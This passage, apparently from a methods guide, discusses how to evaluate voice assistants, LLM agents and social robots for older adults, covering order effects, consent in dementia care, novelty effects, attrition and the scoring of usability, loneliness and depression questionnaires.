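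The order of the conditions is another problem. Everyone used ordinary Alexa first and got ChatGPT after two weeks of practice, so a comparison of the two halves would mix the effect of the LLM with those of growing familiarity, fading novelty and a new phone call from the researcher. The steady error rate suggests that practice made little difference to errors, but it may still have changed what people asked and how often.

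Counterbalancing the order, as in a controlled session, can separate the effect of practice from that of the LLM. Suppose that ordinary Alexa makes errors in 40% of turns at first, that two weeks of practice reduce this by 5 percentage points, and that the LLM reduces it by 10.

| Order | Weeks 1–2 | Weeks 3–4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Alexa, then LLM | 40% | 25% | −15 points |
| LLM, then ordinary Alexa | 30% | 35% | +5 points |

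With only the first row, researchers might attribute the whole 15-point drop to the LLM. With both rows, they can calculate the effect of practice by averaging the two changes (a drop of 5 points) and the effect of the LLM by halving the difference between them (a drop of 10 points).

As in a single session, the first version may affect how people use the second. People who have spent two weeks chatting freely with an LLM might talk to ordinary Alexa the same way and get more errors than they otherwise would.

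Both versions would also have to be equally easy to reach. In this study, ordinary Alexa answered immediately, while ChatGPT required people to open the skill first, which one man called "too complicated, too cumbersome". The skill was useful as a probe because it suggested that this single extra step put most people off and showed that the connection between the two systems needed work. Most of the 20 errors arose from Alexa's listening or from opening and closing the skill, and ChatGPT usually interpreted requests correctly.

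### Frank remarks and real symptoms

Recordings of participants at home include remarks such as "You're a circular idiot" and "I love you". Mahmood and Huang think the participants would have been more reserved in a laboratory. This is plausible, although they did not record the same people in both places. Such remarks are also a useful check on polite answers in an exit interview.

Participants also changed the task they were given. In one structured session at home, 12 older people received descriptions of symptoms and had to ask an LLM-based assistant what might be wrong. Only two kept to the assigned symptoms. Four began with them and then moved on to their own health, and six asked about their own health from the start, including leg cramps at night, trouble sleeping and how their medications interacted. In a similar laboratory study, all 20 younger participants kept to the assigned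 symptoms.

Mahmood and Huang suggest that being at home made people feel safe enough to be more open. But the two groups differed in age as well as place, and older people are more likely to have symptoms they want to ask about, so the comparison doesn't show how much the home contributed.

When participants ask their own questions instead of presenting the assigned symptoms, researchers no longer know the correct answer. This matters if they want to measure how often the assistant gets a diagnosis right, but much less if they want to learn what people would ask. A study with both goals could let people ask their own questions first and then return to the assigned symptoms. It would also need a plan for handling bad advice, because someone might act on an answer about their real medication.

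The researchers became part of participants' lives too. People texted them about the speaker, asked for help with other devices and even suggested holding a graduation party for one of them. Some kept asking for technical help after the study, and the group joked that the researcher had become their "tech support for life". Mahmood and Huang recommend a separate work phone and email address, which protects the researcher's privacy while letting participants stay in touch.

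This friendship probably helped people stay in the study and speak openly, but it makes the results harder to apply elsewhere. Customers don't normally get a friendly expert who answers texts, and participants may praise a device partly because they like the person who brought it. In five of the studies that Karaosmanoglu and colleagues reviewed, taking part in a study helped encourage people to use the robot.

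### Nadine in the nursing home

In care facilities, staff and other residents become part of the study. Tulsulkar, Mishra and colleagues placed Nadine, a seated robot with realistic skin and hair, in a nursing home ward in Singapore (*Can a humanoid social robot stimulate the interactivity of cognitively impaired elderly?*, 2021). Fourteen residents talked to it one at a time over 29 sessions, with help from staff. Nadine could recognise faces, recall earlier conversations, show pictures and play songs.

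Five cameras filmed the sessions, and the team analysed footage from the two that faced the residents. Software measured the residents' movement and estimated their emotions from their facial expressions. Observers also watched the videos and rated the residents' emotions and engagement. Conversations lasted about 15 minutes on average and grew longer over time.

The observers rated residents as happier and more engaged in later sessions, but the software analysis showed no difference in emotional patterns between the first ten sessions and the last ten. The observers may have noticed something the analysis did not detect, or their ratings may have been influenced by an expectation of improvement. Tulsulkar and colleagues also write that the communication and mental abilities of eight residents with cognitive impairment improved. There was no comparison group, so this improvement could have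 come from the robot, the extra attention from staff, or growing familiarity with the sessions.

The researchers had hoped that the robot Nadine would save staff time, but staff activity increased during the study. Residents needed someone to pick up the microphone and hold it for them, and those who spoke only a dialect needed a translator because Nadine used English and Mandarin. The sessions therefore tested a robot with a human assistant rather than a robot working alone.

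After the sessions, the team left Nadine running without staff for three hours each morning for six days to see whether residents would approach it on their own. The reported results focus on residents' expressions, which were mostly neutral or happy. A count of unprompted visits would be better evidence of whether residents wanted its company.

### Staff decide who takes part

Staff in care facilities control researchers' access to residents. In Singapore, a medical social worker and a dementia practitioner helped choose participants. At Mahmood and Huang's partner centre, administrators of the assisted living facility passed messages between residents and researchers. Scheduling was difficult there because each staff member looked after many residents.

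There are good reasons to let staff suggest which residents take part in a study, since staff know who is ill this week, who finds strangers frightening and who might not understand a consent form. But they may also suggest the most cheerful and cooperative residents, which would make almost any agent look good. A paper can help readers judge whether this happened by reporting how many people live in the facility, how many the staff ruled out and why, and how many of the rest declined.

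Staff still act as gatekeepers after recruitment, since they can decide when the robot is on and who sits near it. Tulsulkar and colleagues used the number of visits to Nadine in their analysis, but all the residents they filmed were in wheelchairs. A resident with 20 visits may have liked the robot, or a carer who liked it may have wheeled her over.

### Twenty-nine people playing one game

Nadine also hosted bingo in the same home. *Does elderly enjoy playing Bingo with a robot?* (Mishra, Tulsulkar and colleagues, 2021) compared 24 games led by the robot with two led by staff, with 29 residents in each game. The average smile score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.019 with the robot and 0.010 with staff, a statistically significant difference. The team concluded that residents were happier with Nadine.

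The statistical test treated the footage from each camera as a separate result. The published figures imply that there were 65 pieces of footage, eight of which came from the two staff-led games, each filmed from four angles. Scores from the same game aren't independent, because one dull morning could lower several of them at once.

The residents' results depend on one another as well. When one person wins and laughs, others join in, and when two people quarrel, the whole table may go quiet. Statisticians can estimate how much information a group provides by dividing the number of people, *n*, by

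1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*

where *ρ* is the share of the variation that comes from differences between groups. If *ρ* is 0.1, a group of 29 provides about as much information as eight people tested separately. Playing more games with the same 29 residents shows how much the games vary, but it reveals little about how residents of another home would react. For that, researchers need more homes.

Mishra and colleagues changed how the games were presented as well as who hosted them. Nadine's games had background music, numbers on a television screen, buzzers for the winners and cheering, while staff had used a small whiteboard. Any of these changes could have produced a few more smiles.

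Their interpretation of movement is also a problem. Residents moved less when Nadine hosted bingo, and the team took this as a sign of calm. But in the one-to-one study, which several of the same researchers carried out, they described greater activity as excellent for residents' physical and social development. If either result counts as good, researchers cannot use movement to tell whether the robot failed. Before they see the footage, they should decide whether more or less movement would count as an improvement.

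### Consent from people who may forget giving it

To seek consent for the one-to-one sessions, a researcher, the social worker and the dementia practitioner explained the study together, in a language and at a level each resident could understand, with an interpreter if necessary. Residents could refuse or withdraw at any time.

Someone with dementia may forget having agreed to take part, so researchers can ask again at each session, in one or two short sentences. They can also agree with staff beforehand on what counts as a refusal, since turning away or pushing the microphone aside may be the clearest "no" the person can give. If someone cannot weigh up the decision at all, researchers usually need permission from a legal representative, but that permission shouldn't override the person's own reluctance.

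Residents who visited Nadine less often looked more afraid when they did visit (correlation −0.40). Tulsulkar and colleagues regard this as a missed opportunity and suggest that frightened residents need more time and education. That may be right for some, but others may have been declining to take part in the only way they could, and a cautious researcher would stop inviting them.

The consent process should ask separately about talking to an agent and about letting researchers record the conversation, because these are separate decisions. At the first visit, Mahmood and colleagues took the memory card out of the recorder and played back a few recordings so participants could hear exactly what it would capture. Participants can understand a demonstration like this more easily than a paragraph about audio data.

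### Visitors, spouses and companies

A device in a living room can also record people who never agreed to take part. Mahmood and colleagues' recorder picked up a wife telling her husband that he was asking for a timer in the wrong way. Both were participants, but it could also have recorded a visiting daughter who was not. A red light showed when the recorder was running, though a visitor probably wouldn't know what it meant. Alexa also switched on by accident 15 times, so the recorder could start when nobody was talking to Alexa.

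A notice beside the device and a simple way to turn it off when guests arrive help protect visitors' privacy. Researchers can also let households review recordings and delete some before handing them over, and can tell transcribers to leave out anyone who has not consented. Cameras are harder to manage in a shared ward because other residents and staff may walk into view. Preventing this may require moving the agent to a separate room, which makes the setting less natural.

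In their earlier studies, Zubatiy and colleagues told participants not to reveal important personal details because the information would go to Google. This protected participants but made the test less realistic, since they wanted a speaker that knew about them. Robin's LLM runs on a university system that complies with US health privacy law, and participants can tell it much more. However, Robin works through an Amazon speaker, and apps on these speakers normally rely on Amazon to turn speech into text. A consent form should therefore explain where the audio is sent as well as where the LLM runs.

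### When the model changes halfway through

Suppose the kitchen speaker uses an LLM that the company rents from a provider. In week five of an eight-week study, the provider replaces the model, so from then on the researchers are testing a different agent under the same name. Ruth's conversations had averaged four minutes and now average six. She may have grown fond of the speaker, or the new model may talk more.

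Starting households on different dates makes it easier to tell whether a change comes from a model update or from how long people have used the agent. If every household starts on the same Monday, an update in the fifth week reaches all of them at the same stage of use. With staggered starts, the update reaches one home in its second week and another in its sixth, so a change that appears in every home on the same date probably comes from the update.

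It is better to keep the model from changing during the study. Researchers can ask the provider for a fixed version, after checking that it will remain available until the study ends, or run a model on their own computers. Other parts of the system may still change, such as Alexa's standard features, which Amazon controls and Robin's participants can still use. To detect unannounced changes, researchers can ask the agent the same 20 questions every night. An LLM may word its answers differently each time, so they should look for lasting shifts in length, refusals or mistakes.

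The research team can cause the same problem by editing the prompt, the standing instructions for the model's behaviour. Hutchinson and colleagues' rule of not changing a probe during the trial is a good default. But if the speaker tells Ruth to take a double dose, the team has to fix the prompt that day. They can then report the date of the change and analyse the conversations before and after it separately.

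| What to log | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact model version and settings for every reply | Researchers can tell which conversations came after an update |
| The full prompt, with the date of every edit | One new line can change how much the agent talks or what it refuses to discuss |
| The transcript the model received and any stored memories the software added | Researchers can tell a mishearing from a bad reply |
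| Failures, including delays, refusals and missing replies | A broken agent can otherwise look like a bored participant |
| Repairs, calls and visits by the research team | These may explain a gap or a sudden rise in use |

Stored memories need their own entry because they can change an agent's behavior even when the model and prompt stay the same. By week eight, a speaker with a stored memory of Ruth's dizziness will answer her differently than it did on the first day.

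### Taking the agent away

At the end of the month with Alexa, households could keep the speaker or take $50, roughly its price. Twelve of the 15 kept it. Many may have done so because it was useful, but some had also become attached to it. One woman who lived alone felt at first that Alexa was intruding, but later enjoyed having someone to say good morning to. Tulsulkar and colleagues cite a study of another robot, Pepper, in which participants showed strong emotions when they had to let it go.

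Mahmood and Huang suggest using devices cheap enough to leave behind, offering an affordable alternative or longer access, and holding a final conversation to help people adjust. With an LLM agent, though, leaving the device may not be enough. If the model runs on a university server that shuts down when the funding ends, Ruth keeps a speaker that no longer has any information about her. Before people agree to take part, researchers should tell them which functions will stop and when.

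The agent may also hold stories that its user has told nobody else. *MeBo Leaves a Piece of You Behind* tested a voice companion for personal memories in a single session, and the companion's design raised questions about who may see those memories and what happens to them when the user or the agent is gone. A deployment has to answer both questions. Researchers could let participants choose at the last visit whether to keep a copy, pass it to someone they name or have everything deleted, and should ask them at the start what they want if they die or become too ill to decide.

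A farewell visit may not be enough for someone with dementia, because she may look for the robot again the next morning. Relatives or staff will then have to explain where it has gone, so the researchers should agree with them on what to say before removing the robot.

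## How long does a study need to last?

How long a study needs to last depends on its question. Mahmood and colleagues' month-long home study of Alexa cannot show what people would do with it in the sixth month. Among the quantitative experiments that An and colleagues reviewed, the shortest averaged 27.3 minutes and had an agent explain medication instructions. The longest ran for 388 days and had a conversational system monitor people's health at home. Both lengths may have been sensible for those purposes.

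Few claims about health are based on long studies. The review includes 36 studies that reported effects on older people's health, and 26 of them found a positive effect. An and colleagues count only five that observed people for more than two months, but one of those lasted exactly two months.

It also helps to check how long people had the agent, not only how long researchers measured them. *Coaching Through Technology*, a 2020 review, covered eight trials of virtual coaching in which the coaching lasted one to 12 weeks but follow-up lasted up to 12 months. Someone assessed at 12 months may have spent most of the year without a coach.

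### Minutes, weeks and months

A session of a few minutes can show whether people manage to start a conversation, hear the replies and correct a mistake, but some faults appear only with repeated use. *It's just like you talk to a friend* (Bickmore, Caruso and colleagues, 2005) describes an earlier test in which students and staff at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) talked to an on-screen exercise coach every day for 30 days. Many found the coach repetitive after a week or two, and several said this made them less motivated to exercise.

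The lengths below are rules of thumb.

| Question | Shortest sensible study | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Can people start using the agent and follow what it says? | Under an hour | Most of the early obstacles appear at once |
| Does it become repetitive or annoying? | Two to four weeks | People need to hear the same lines many times |
| Does it become part of a daily routine? | Two to three months | Early curiosity has to fade first |
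| Does it improve health, or do people become lastingly attached to it? | Six months to a year | Change is slow, and illness or the time of year can hide it |
| Does it help in an emergency? | A year or more, in many homes | Emergencies are rare |

How much people walk depends a good deal on the time of year. The 2005 study of the exercise coach ran in Boston from July to December, as the weather grew steadily less pleasant for going out.

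### Why early use can mislead

The novelty effect is a change in use or mood that occurs because the agent is new and that fades as people get used to it. According to research cited in *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026), the effect is strongest just after people receive a technology or researchers modify it. Use often surges and then levels off. Adding a feature halfway through a study can therefore cause a second surge.

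A break may also lead to a rise in use. *Interacting with Alexa* (2026) follows one person with Down syndrome over nine months. Use did not gradually decline, and it reached its highest monthly level after an interruption. The participant was not an older adult, but the case shows why researchers should record holidays and hospital stays before they interpret a peak in the log.

Suppose Ruth talks to her kitchen speaker 70 times in the first week. She asks for jokes, the weather and the height of the Eiffel Tower. Eventually she settles at 14 interactions a week, or two a day, mostly about her tablets. The excess over that settled level starts at 56 and halves every two weeks, so her use in week *n* is

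14 + 56 × (½)^((*n* − 1)/2)

| Length of study | Average interactions per week | Interactions in the final week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 70 | 70 |
| 4 weeks | 50 | 34 |
| 12 weeks | 30 | 15 |
| 52 weeks | 18 | 14 |

All four rows describe the same woman and the same speaker. A one-week study gives a figure five times her settled use, and the 12-week average is still about double it. Averaging only the last four of the 12 weeks gives about 16, which removes most of the error in the 12-week figure. Researchers who run a long study but publish only one overall average lose much of the benefit of the extra weeks.

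Whether the decline counts as a failure depends on what the speaker is for. Two interactions a day may be what the company wanted from a reminder agent, but the same decline would be disappointing for a companion meant to keep Ruth talking.

### Why early use can also undersell an agent

A short study can also have the opposite problem and miss what people learn slowly. In Mahmood and Huang's design workshops, a newcomer asked whether a health assistant could warn people about high pollen levels. Two participants with more experience knew that Alexa already gave pollen counts on request. They suggested that the assistant could monitor the count and remind people to take their allergy medication. Another participant had gotten two more speakers since the month-long study, one for her office and one for her bedroom.

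Ratings can also rise as people get used to an agent, and a single session would miss this change. Viranda and colleagues had people use the voice agent ARC for three days. Ratings of its usefulness and attitudes towards using it improved modestly after the first day, while intention to use it stayed about the same. One participant in Bickmore and colleagues' home study said that the coach "took getting used to" but seemed familiar by the third or fourth night.

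People may use an agent less as the novelty fades but more as they slowly learn what it can do, so their total use can stay about the same. For example, a participant might stop asking for jokes and start asking about her appointments, and her weekly total may hardly change. Researchers therefore need to look at what people use the agent for as well as how often.

### An exercise coach for two months, then for a year

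The exercise coach, an animated woman called Laura, is one of the few agents that researchers have tested with older people over both a short and a long period. In the 2005 study, Bickmore and colleagues randomly assigned 21 patients from a Boston geriatric clinic, with an average age of 74, to use Laura or to receive leaflets about walking. Both groups had pedometers. The ten people assigned to Laura received a touch-screen computer at home and talked with her for five to ten minutes a day, choosing their answers from a list. Laura asked how far they had walked, discussed what was stopping them from walking more and agreed a goal for the next day.

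Over two months, daily steps rose by an estimated 411 per week in the group coached by Laura and by 84 per week in the other group (p = .004). But people typically went from talking to Laura daily in the first week to only once or twice a week by the end. They still rated their wish to continue at an average of 6.4 out of 7, so a questionnaire at the end would not have shown the decline in use.

The 411 figure comes from fitting a straight line to each group's steps. If people walked more for a month and then levelled off, the line would still show a steady rise. It also can't be extended beyond the study, since after a year it would give about 21,000 extra steps a day.

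A later and much larger trial, *A Randomized Controlled Trial of an Automated Exercise Coach for Older Adults* (Bickmore, Silliman and colleagues, 2013), recruited 263 inactive people with an average age of 71 from three Boston clinics. One group had the coach on a tablet at home for two months. For the next ten months, they could talk to it only at a kiosk in their clinic's waiting room. The control group had pedometers throughout but no coach. The table gives average daily steps over the 30 days before each interview.

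| Time | With the coach | Pedometer only | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 4,041 | 3,499 | 542 | .01 |
| 12 months | 3,861 | 3,383 | 478 | .09 |

The 12-month difference, the main outcome, was not statistically significant. According to the trial's abstract, the effect "waned", and An and colleagues suggest the novelty effect as a reason. But the difference shrank by only 64 steps, or 12%, between two and 12 months. It lost significance mostly because the estimate became less precise. The published p-values imply a margin of error about a third wider at 12 months than at two, perhaps because fewer people supplied data or because their walking varied more. With the two-month precision, the 12-month difference of 478 steps would have been significant (p roughly .02).

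The 95% confidence interval at 12 months, calculated from the same figures, runs from about 75 fewer steps a day to about 1,030 more, so the effect may have disappeared or lasted in full. Among participants with adequate health literacy (the ability to understand and use medical information), the coach group walked significantly more at both two and 12 months. Among the others, there was no significant difference at either point.

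### Did people tire of the coach, or lose it?

Even if the effect did fade, novelty wearing off is only one explanation. After two months, people went from having a coach at home to having one in a waiting room they might seldom visit, so the effect may have faded because they had less access to the coach.

To find out why walking declines, researchers could randomly choose half the tablet users to keep their tablets after the second month. If walking declined only among those who gave them back, losing access to the coach would be the likely cause. If it declined equally in both halves, the coach would probably have lost its influence.

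A later Californian trial continued the coaching for a full year. According to NEJM Journal Watch, it included 245 inactive adults with an average age of 62 at ten community centres, and offered each up to 28 advice sessions with either a virtual adviser or a trained human one. After 12 months, people with the virtual adviser were walking 154 minutes a week more than at the start, and those with a human adviser 132 minutes more, according to Northeastern University's *The new fitness coach might not have a body*.

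This suggests that gains can last as long as the coaching continues. It is weak evidence that access explains the Boston result, because the participants were younger, every group had an adviser, and 28 sessions a year is only about one a fortnight. People who see a coach that rarely may also take longer to get bored.

A trial described in *Comparison of Smart Display Versus Laptop Platforms for an eHealth Intervention* (2025) gives older people with several chronic conditions the same health programme for 12 months, on either a voice-based display or a laptop, and surveys them again at 18 months. This should let researchers compare how people are doing at the end of the programme with how they are doing six months later.

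### A month with a robot or a face on a screen

Sidner, Bickmore and colleagues (2018), in *Creating New Technologies for Companionable Agents to Support Isolated Older Adults*, compared robot and on-screen versions of a companion in a month-long study of 44 adults. People preferred the robot and trusted it more, according to *Designing social robots for older adults*. The same source describes a six-week home study of a weight-loss coach, in which a robot also kept people more engaged than a computer version did.

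Comparing two new agents removes the novelty effect only if both are equally novel, and a robot in the living room is probably more novel than another screen. Suppose people start by talking to the robot 98 times a week and the screen 42 times, but eventually talk to each 14 times a week. If the excess over 14 again halves every two weeks, the robot will average about 68 interactions a week over the first month and the screen about 32. A month-long study would show a large advantage for the robot that later disappears.

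The month-long result doesn't show that this happened, and trust may well last longer than curiosity. But someone deciding whether to pay more for a robot that should last five years would want to know whether the gap was already closing in week four.

### Seven months of check-ins

Use does not always drop sharply over time. Jang, Ji and colleagues (2025) gave smart speakers to 100 frail or nearly frail people in a South Korean county (*Voice-Based Remote Care Program for Vulnerable Older Adults in a Rural Community*). The programme officially lasted six months, but the usage figures cover 214 days. The median participant used the speaker on 184 of those days, with about 2.4 interactions a day.

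The programme encouraged this. The speaker asked scheduled questions about people's well-being, and health centre staff phoned anyone who did not respond for three days. The study therefore shows that people will keep answering a speaker when a health service monitors their responses. It provides less evidence about whether they would use the speaker without being prompted.

The published totals also don't show how each person's use changed over time. Someone could reach 184 days by talking to the speaker five times a day in the first month and once a day in the last. Individual totals ranged from seven interactions to 2,136, so the median describes few people well.

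Even seven months was too short to test the emergency function. Participants activated it three times, each time because the speaker misinterpreted what they said. Forty of the 100 participants had fallen in the year before the study, so some probably fell during it too, but either didn't need help or didn't ask the speaker for it.

As with the exercise coach, people can stop using something they say they want. *Smart Speakers for Health and Well-Being of Older Adults*, a 2025 review, reports that use of physical activity programmes started well and then declined, although participants still intended to continue. A long study with a questionnaire but no usage log could easily miss the decline.

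### Who leaves, and who never joins

Attrition is the loss of participants before a study ends. Jang and colleagues lost only four of their 100 participants, one who died and three who moved away. But this 96% completion rate applies only to people who were keen enough to join. After the researchers excluded people with poor hearing, cognitive impairment or a short life expectancy, 350 candidates remained, and 250 of them refused to take part.

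Selection is even stronger when researchers recruit people who have used an agent for a long time. For *Studying Exploration & Long-Term Use of Voice Assistants by Older Adults*, Upadhyay, Heung and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten residents of a long-term care community who had used Alexa devices for at least a year. Long-term users can explain how they learned to use the device and why they kept it, but interviews with them don't show how many of their neighbours stopped using theirs.

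Analysing only the people who finish a study usually overstates the agent's benefit. Suppose 40 people each receive a kitchen speaker that runs the agent. Thirty finish the study, and their loneliness scores fall by an average of four points. The other ten leave because the speaker annoys them, and their scores do not change. The average improvement is four points among those who finished, but only three among everyone who started.

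Attrition can make interest appear to grow when it is falling. If ten people talk to a smart speaker 20 times a week and ten others talk to it four times, the average is 12. If the second ten drop out, the average among those who remain rises to 20, though nobody is talking to it more.

Randomised trials usually protect against bias with an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps all participants in the groups they were randomly assigned to, whatever they went on to do. The 2005 study of Laura did this, so its results include four people who withdrew and a woman who never switched on the computer, although she claimed to have used it.

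This kind of analysis cannot make up for missing measurements. The published statistics imply that the control group's before-and-after comparison of loneliness covered only eight of its 11 members. That comparison showed a significant fall in loneliness, which Bickmore and colleagues had not expected and found hard to explain. The three missing people may partly explain the fall.

A paper should report how many people the researchers invited, how many refused, how many started and how many left, with the date and reason for each departure. It should also report how those who left differed at the start from those who stayed, and whether the main result holds if we assume that those who left did not improve. It should count people who left the study separately from people who stopped using the agent, because a participant can attend every interview without having touched the device for weeks.

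The reasons people give for leaving a study may not be the real ones. All four people who withdrew from the 2005 study reportedly did so because of their own or a relative's health. That is plausible at 74, but health is also a polite excuse for someone who finds the coach boring. Usage logs from the weeks before a withdrawal can help researchers tell which it was.

### What another month costs

Long studies are rare partly because they take so much work. Mahmood and Huang cite a review that found only 21 longitudinal studies of voice assistants in older people's homes. Calling each of 50 participants for 15 minutes a week takes 650 hours over a year, not counting home visits or device repairs.

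Illness then reduces the sample. The 2005 study lost four of its 21 participants in two months. At that rate, about six would have remained after a year. Jang and colleagues had much smaller losses, so attrition this high is not inevitable. Still, a team planning a year-long study of people in their eighties should recruit more people than its final analysis needs.

Equipment also has more time to fail in a long study than in an hour-long laboratory session. Jang and colleagues' programme included automated phone calls to check on people's health. Everyone answered in the first and third months, but in the fifth month five calls failed because of connection problems.

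By the time a long study is published, its agent may be out of date. The 2013 trial was published more than four years after it began in April 2009. People in the 2005 study chose their replies to Laura from a list because the researchers considered speech recognition too unreliable for free conversation. An LLM-based agent can let people answer in their own words, so complaints about the list would not apply to it. However, An and colleagues point out that concerns about trust and privacy may persist.

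## What should be measured, and can the measures be trusted?

Suppose Ruth has had the kitchen speaker for three months, and the company wants to know whether it has helped her. The company can give her a questionnaire, check whether she takes the right tablets, read the speaker's log, or talk to her and watch her use it. These methods often give different results because each leaves something out.

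| Source | What it can show | What it easily misses |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | How people say they feel, in numbers that researchers can compare | Anything the questions don't cover |
| Task performance | Whether people do what the agent is meant to help with | Whether they like it; a companion has no obvious task |
| Interaction logs | What people and the agent said, and when | Why someone stayed silent, and what they did next |
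| Interviews and observation | Why people use the agent or avoid it | How common a problem is, and what people forget or are too polite to mention |

Evaluators should choose their main source of data according to the claim they are testing. If the company says its speaker helps people take their medication, it needs to count tablets, because Ruth's "yes" to the speaker shows only that she said she took hers. *A Collaborative Approach to Support Medication Management in Older Adults* (Mathur, Dhodapkar and colleagues, 2022) quotes a man with MCI whose doctor always asks whether he and his partner take their medicines regularly. "We always feel like we have to say yes," he said. He suggested that the speaker could tell the doctor instead, but it would only be passing on what he had told it.

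### Three common questionnaires

On the **System Usability Scale (SUS)**, people rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). *AI-Based Rehabilitation System for Congenital Muscular Torticollis* lists them all. The odd-numbered statements are favourable, such as "I thought the system was easy to use", and the even-numbered ones are unfavourable, such as "I found the system very cumbersome to use". Researchers subtract 1 from each answer to a favourable statement, subtract each answer to an unfavourable one from 5, add up the results and multiply by 2.5. Moving one answer by one step therefore changes the total by 2.5 points. None of the statements is about whether an agent understood people, interrupted them or gave sound advice, so a smart speaker that recommended the wrong dose could still get a high score.

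The full **UCLA Loneliness Scale** has 20 items about how often people have feelings such as being left out, each answered from 1 (never) to 4 (always). Eleven items describe loneliness and nine describe its absence, according to *The Role of Functional Deficits, Depression, and Cognitive Symptoms*. Researchers reverse the scores for those nine and add up all 20 for a total between 20 and 80. The scale has no clinical cut-off, and papers group the scores into levels differently. A score of 44 is "moderate" in the paper above but "high" in *Frailty Assessment and Its Impact on Loneliness among Older Adults*.

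A loneliness score can also mislead if it's reported without the version of the scale, because there are several. On the usual version, 30 means low loneliness. *The MIPAM trial* scores the same 20 items from 0 to 60, so a 30 there equals 50 on the usual version. *Loneliness in older women* uses ten items and gives higher scores to people who are less lonely, which makes 30 "moderate". *Risk factors for loneliness* describes a three-item version that covers lack of companionship, feeling left out and feeling isolated. It has 17 fewer questions than the usual version, which helps when participants are tired, but its scores range only from 3 to 9, so it can't detect small changes.

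Scores on the loneliness scale also correlate with depression. *The MIPAM trial* cites a correlation of 0.59, not far below the scale's correlations of 0.69 and 0.73 with other measures of loneliness. An agent that cheers people up might therefore lower their loneliness scores even if they feel no closer to anyone.

**Geriatric Depression Scale (GDS).** The short form, the GDS-15, has 15 yes-or-no questions about things like mood, energy and hopelessness. Each answer that suggests depression adds a point. *The independent association of nutritional status with quality of life* treats a score of 0 to 4 as no depression, 5 to 8 as mild, 9 to 11 as moderate and 12 to 15 as severe. The original has 30 questions, and *Health-Promoting Lifestyles and Depression in Urban Elderly Chinese* uses a cut-off of 11 for that version.

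On five of the 15 questions, such as whether the person feels happy most of the time, "no" is the answer that suggests depression. *The impact of fatigue severity and depression level* describes giving a point for every "yes" and doesn't mention these exceptions. Taken literally, this method would give 5 points to someone whose answers showed no sign of depression and label them mildly depressed. The same paper says the questions are about the past week, so people who answer them the day after first meeting an agent are mostly describing a week without it.

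### How large does a change have to be?

One person's score can change by chance. A common test is whether the change is larger than

1.96 × SD × √(2(1 − *r*))

where SD is the standard deviation of the scores and *r* is the scale's reliability, from 0 to 1. Suppose UCLA scores have a standard deviation of 10. *The Role of Functional Deficits, Depression, and Cognitive Symptoms* gives a correlation of 0.73 between scores two months apart. With that value, Ruth's score would have to change by about 14 points. The paper also gives a value of 0.96 for how closely the items agree with one another, and with that value 5.5 points would be enough.

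The 14-point threshold is probably too strict, because some people's loneliness really does change in two months, and the 5.5-point threshold is probably too lenient, because it ignores day-to-day variation. *Predictors and moderators of outcome of ICBT for loneliness* bases its threshold on agreement between items. On a nine-item version scored from 9 to 36, it counts a fall of 2.7 to 2.9 points as a reliable improvement.

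Group averages are steadier than individual scores because individual fluctuations partly cancel out. The 3.1-point difference in the BOCCO emo trial can therefore be real, even though a change that small in one participant's score would prove nothing.

A real change may be too small to matter. Kounali, Button and colleagues (2022), in *How much change is enough?*, define the minimum clinically important difference as the smallest reduction in symptoms that matters to patients. They interviewed 400 patients four times, two weeks apart. Each time, the patients filled in three questionnaires on depression and anxiety and rated how much they had changed. Comparing the scores with these ratings shows how far scores fall among people who say they feel better.

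*Optimal dose and type of exercise to improve depressive symptoms* estimates the smallest important change on the GDS-15 at 1.3 to 1.6 points, which is 0.4 to 0.5 of a standard deviation. This benchmark is easy to calculate, but it depends on how much scores vary, and a patient might not notice a change of that size.

### What 127 usability studies used

Pavão, Bastardo and colleagues (2026), in *Usability and User Experience Assessment of Health Care Conversational Agents*, reviewed 127 studies that rated health agents with validated questionnaires, meaning ones tested for accuracy and consistency. The studies used ten such questionnaires. The System Usability Scale (SUS) appeared in 91 studies, and the next most common, the User Experience Questionnaire, in 15. Only the Chatbot Usability Questionnaire, which six studies used, was specifically suited to conversational agents. The review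 also names four newer scales for such agents, but none of the studies used them.

The table shows median SUS scores, with the number of scores in brackets.

| Type of agent | All participants | Adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 78.7 (58) | 79.5 (51) | 64.1 (6) |
| Voice | 69.6 (18) | 72.1 (13) | 59.7 (5) |
| Embodied | 72.8 (26) | 74.4 (18) | 63.8 (8) |

Text agents scored significantly higher than the others, but part of their lead may reflect who tested them. Older adults gave lower scores, and they contributed about one in ten of the scores for text agents but three in ten of the scores for the rest. Older adults gave text and embodied agents nearly the same scores, though this is weak evidence because there are so few of them.

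The comparison of agent types also includes 102 scores, although only 91 studies used the SUS. Some studies must have contributed more than one score, but the statistical test treats all 102 as independent. The review also gives inconsistent ranges for the scores, 51.4 to 93.8 and 30.1 to 97.0.

Pavão and colleagues call a score of 70 or more good, whereas *Usability of a Tablet-Based Cognitive Assessment Administered by Medical Assistants* calls scores from 53 to 73.5 good. Retirement-community residents gave Chen and colleagues' chatbot 60.5, which is good by the second standard but not the first. Comparing an agent with a similar one that similar people have tested is more useful than relying on these labels.

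Older adults made up 875 of the 7,040 participants in the review. Just over half of the 127 studies had 30 participants or fewer, and only 44 met the reviewers' criterion for continuous, prolonged use. A typical SUS score for a health agent therefore comes from a small group of mostly younger people who have used it only briefly.

### Ceilings, agreement and helpers

A ceiling effect occurs when people start so close to the best possible score that they have little room to improve. Suppose an agent lowers GDS-15 scores by two points in everyone whose score can fall that far. If half the participants start at 4 and half at 0, the average falls by only one point. Murayama and Takase reduced this problem in the BOCCO emo trial by recruiting only people who were already lonely.

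Some people tend to agree with whatever they read. Mixing favourable and unfavourable items reduces this bias, because agreeing with one kind offsets agreeing with the other. Anyone who gives the same answer to all ten SUS statements scores exactly 50. Answering "always" to the whole UCLA scale gives 53, close to the middle. But answering "yes" to the whole GDS-15 gives 10, which counts as moderate depression. Researchers should therefore check the individual answers as well as the total, since identical answers are easy to spot.

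Mixing positively and negatively worded items in a questionnaire does not prevent politeness from biasing the answers, because someone who wants to please the researcher will agree that the speaker is easy to use and disagree that it is cumbersome.

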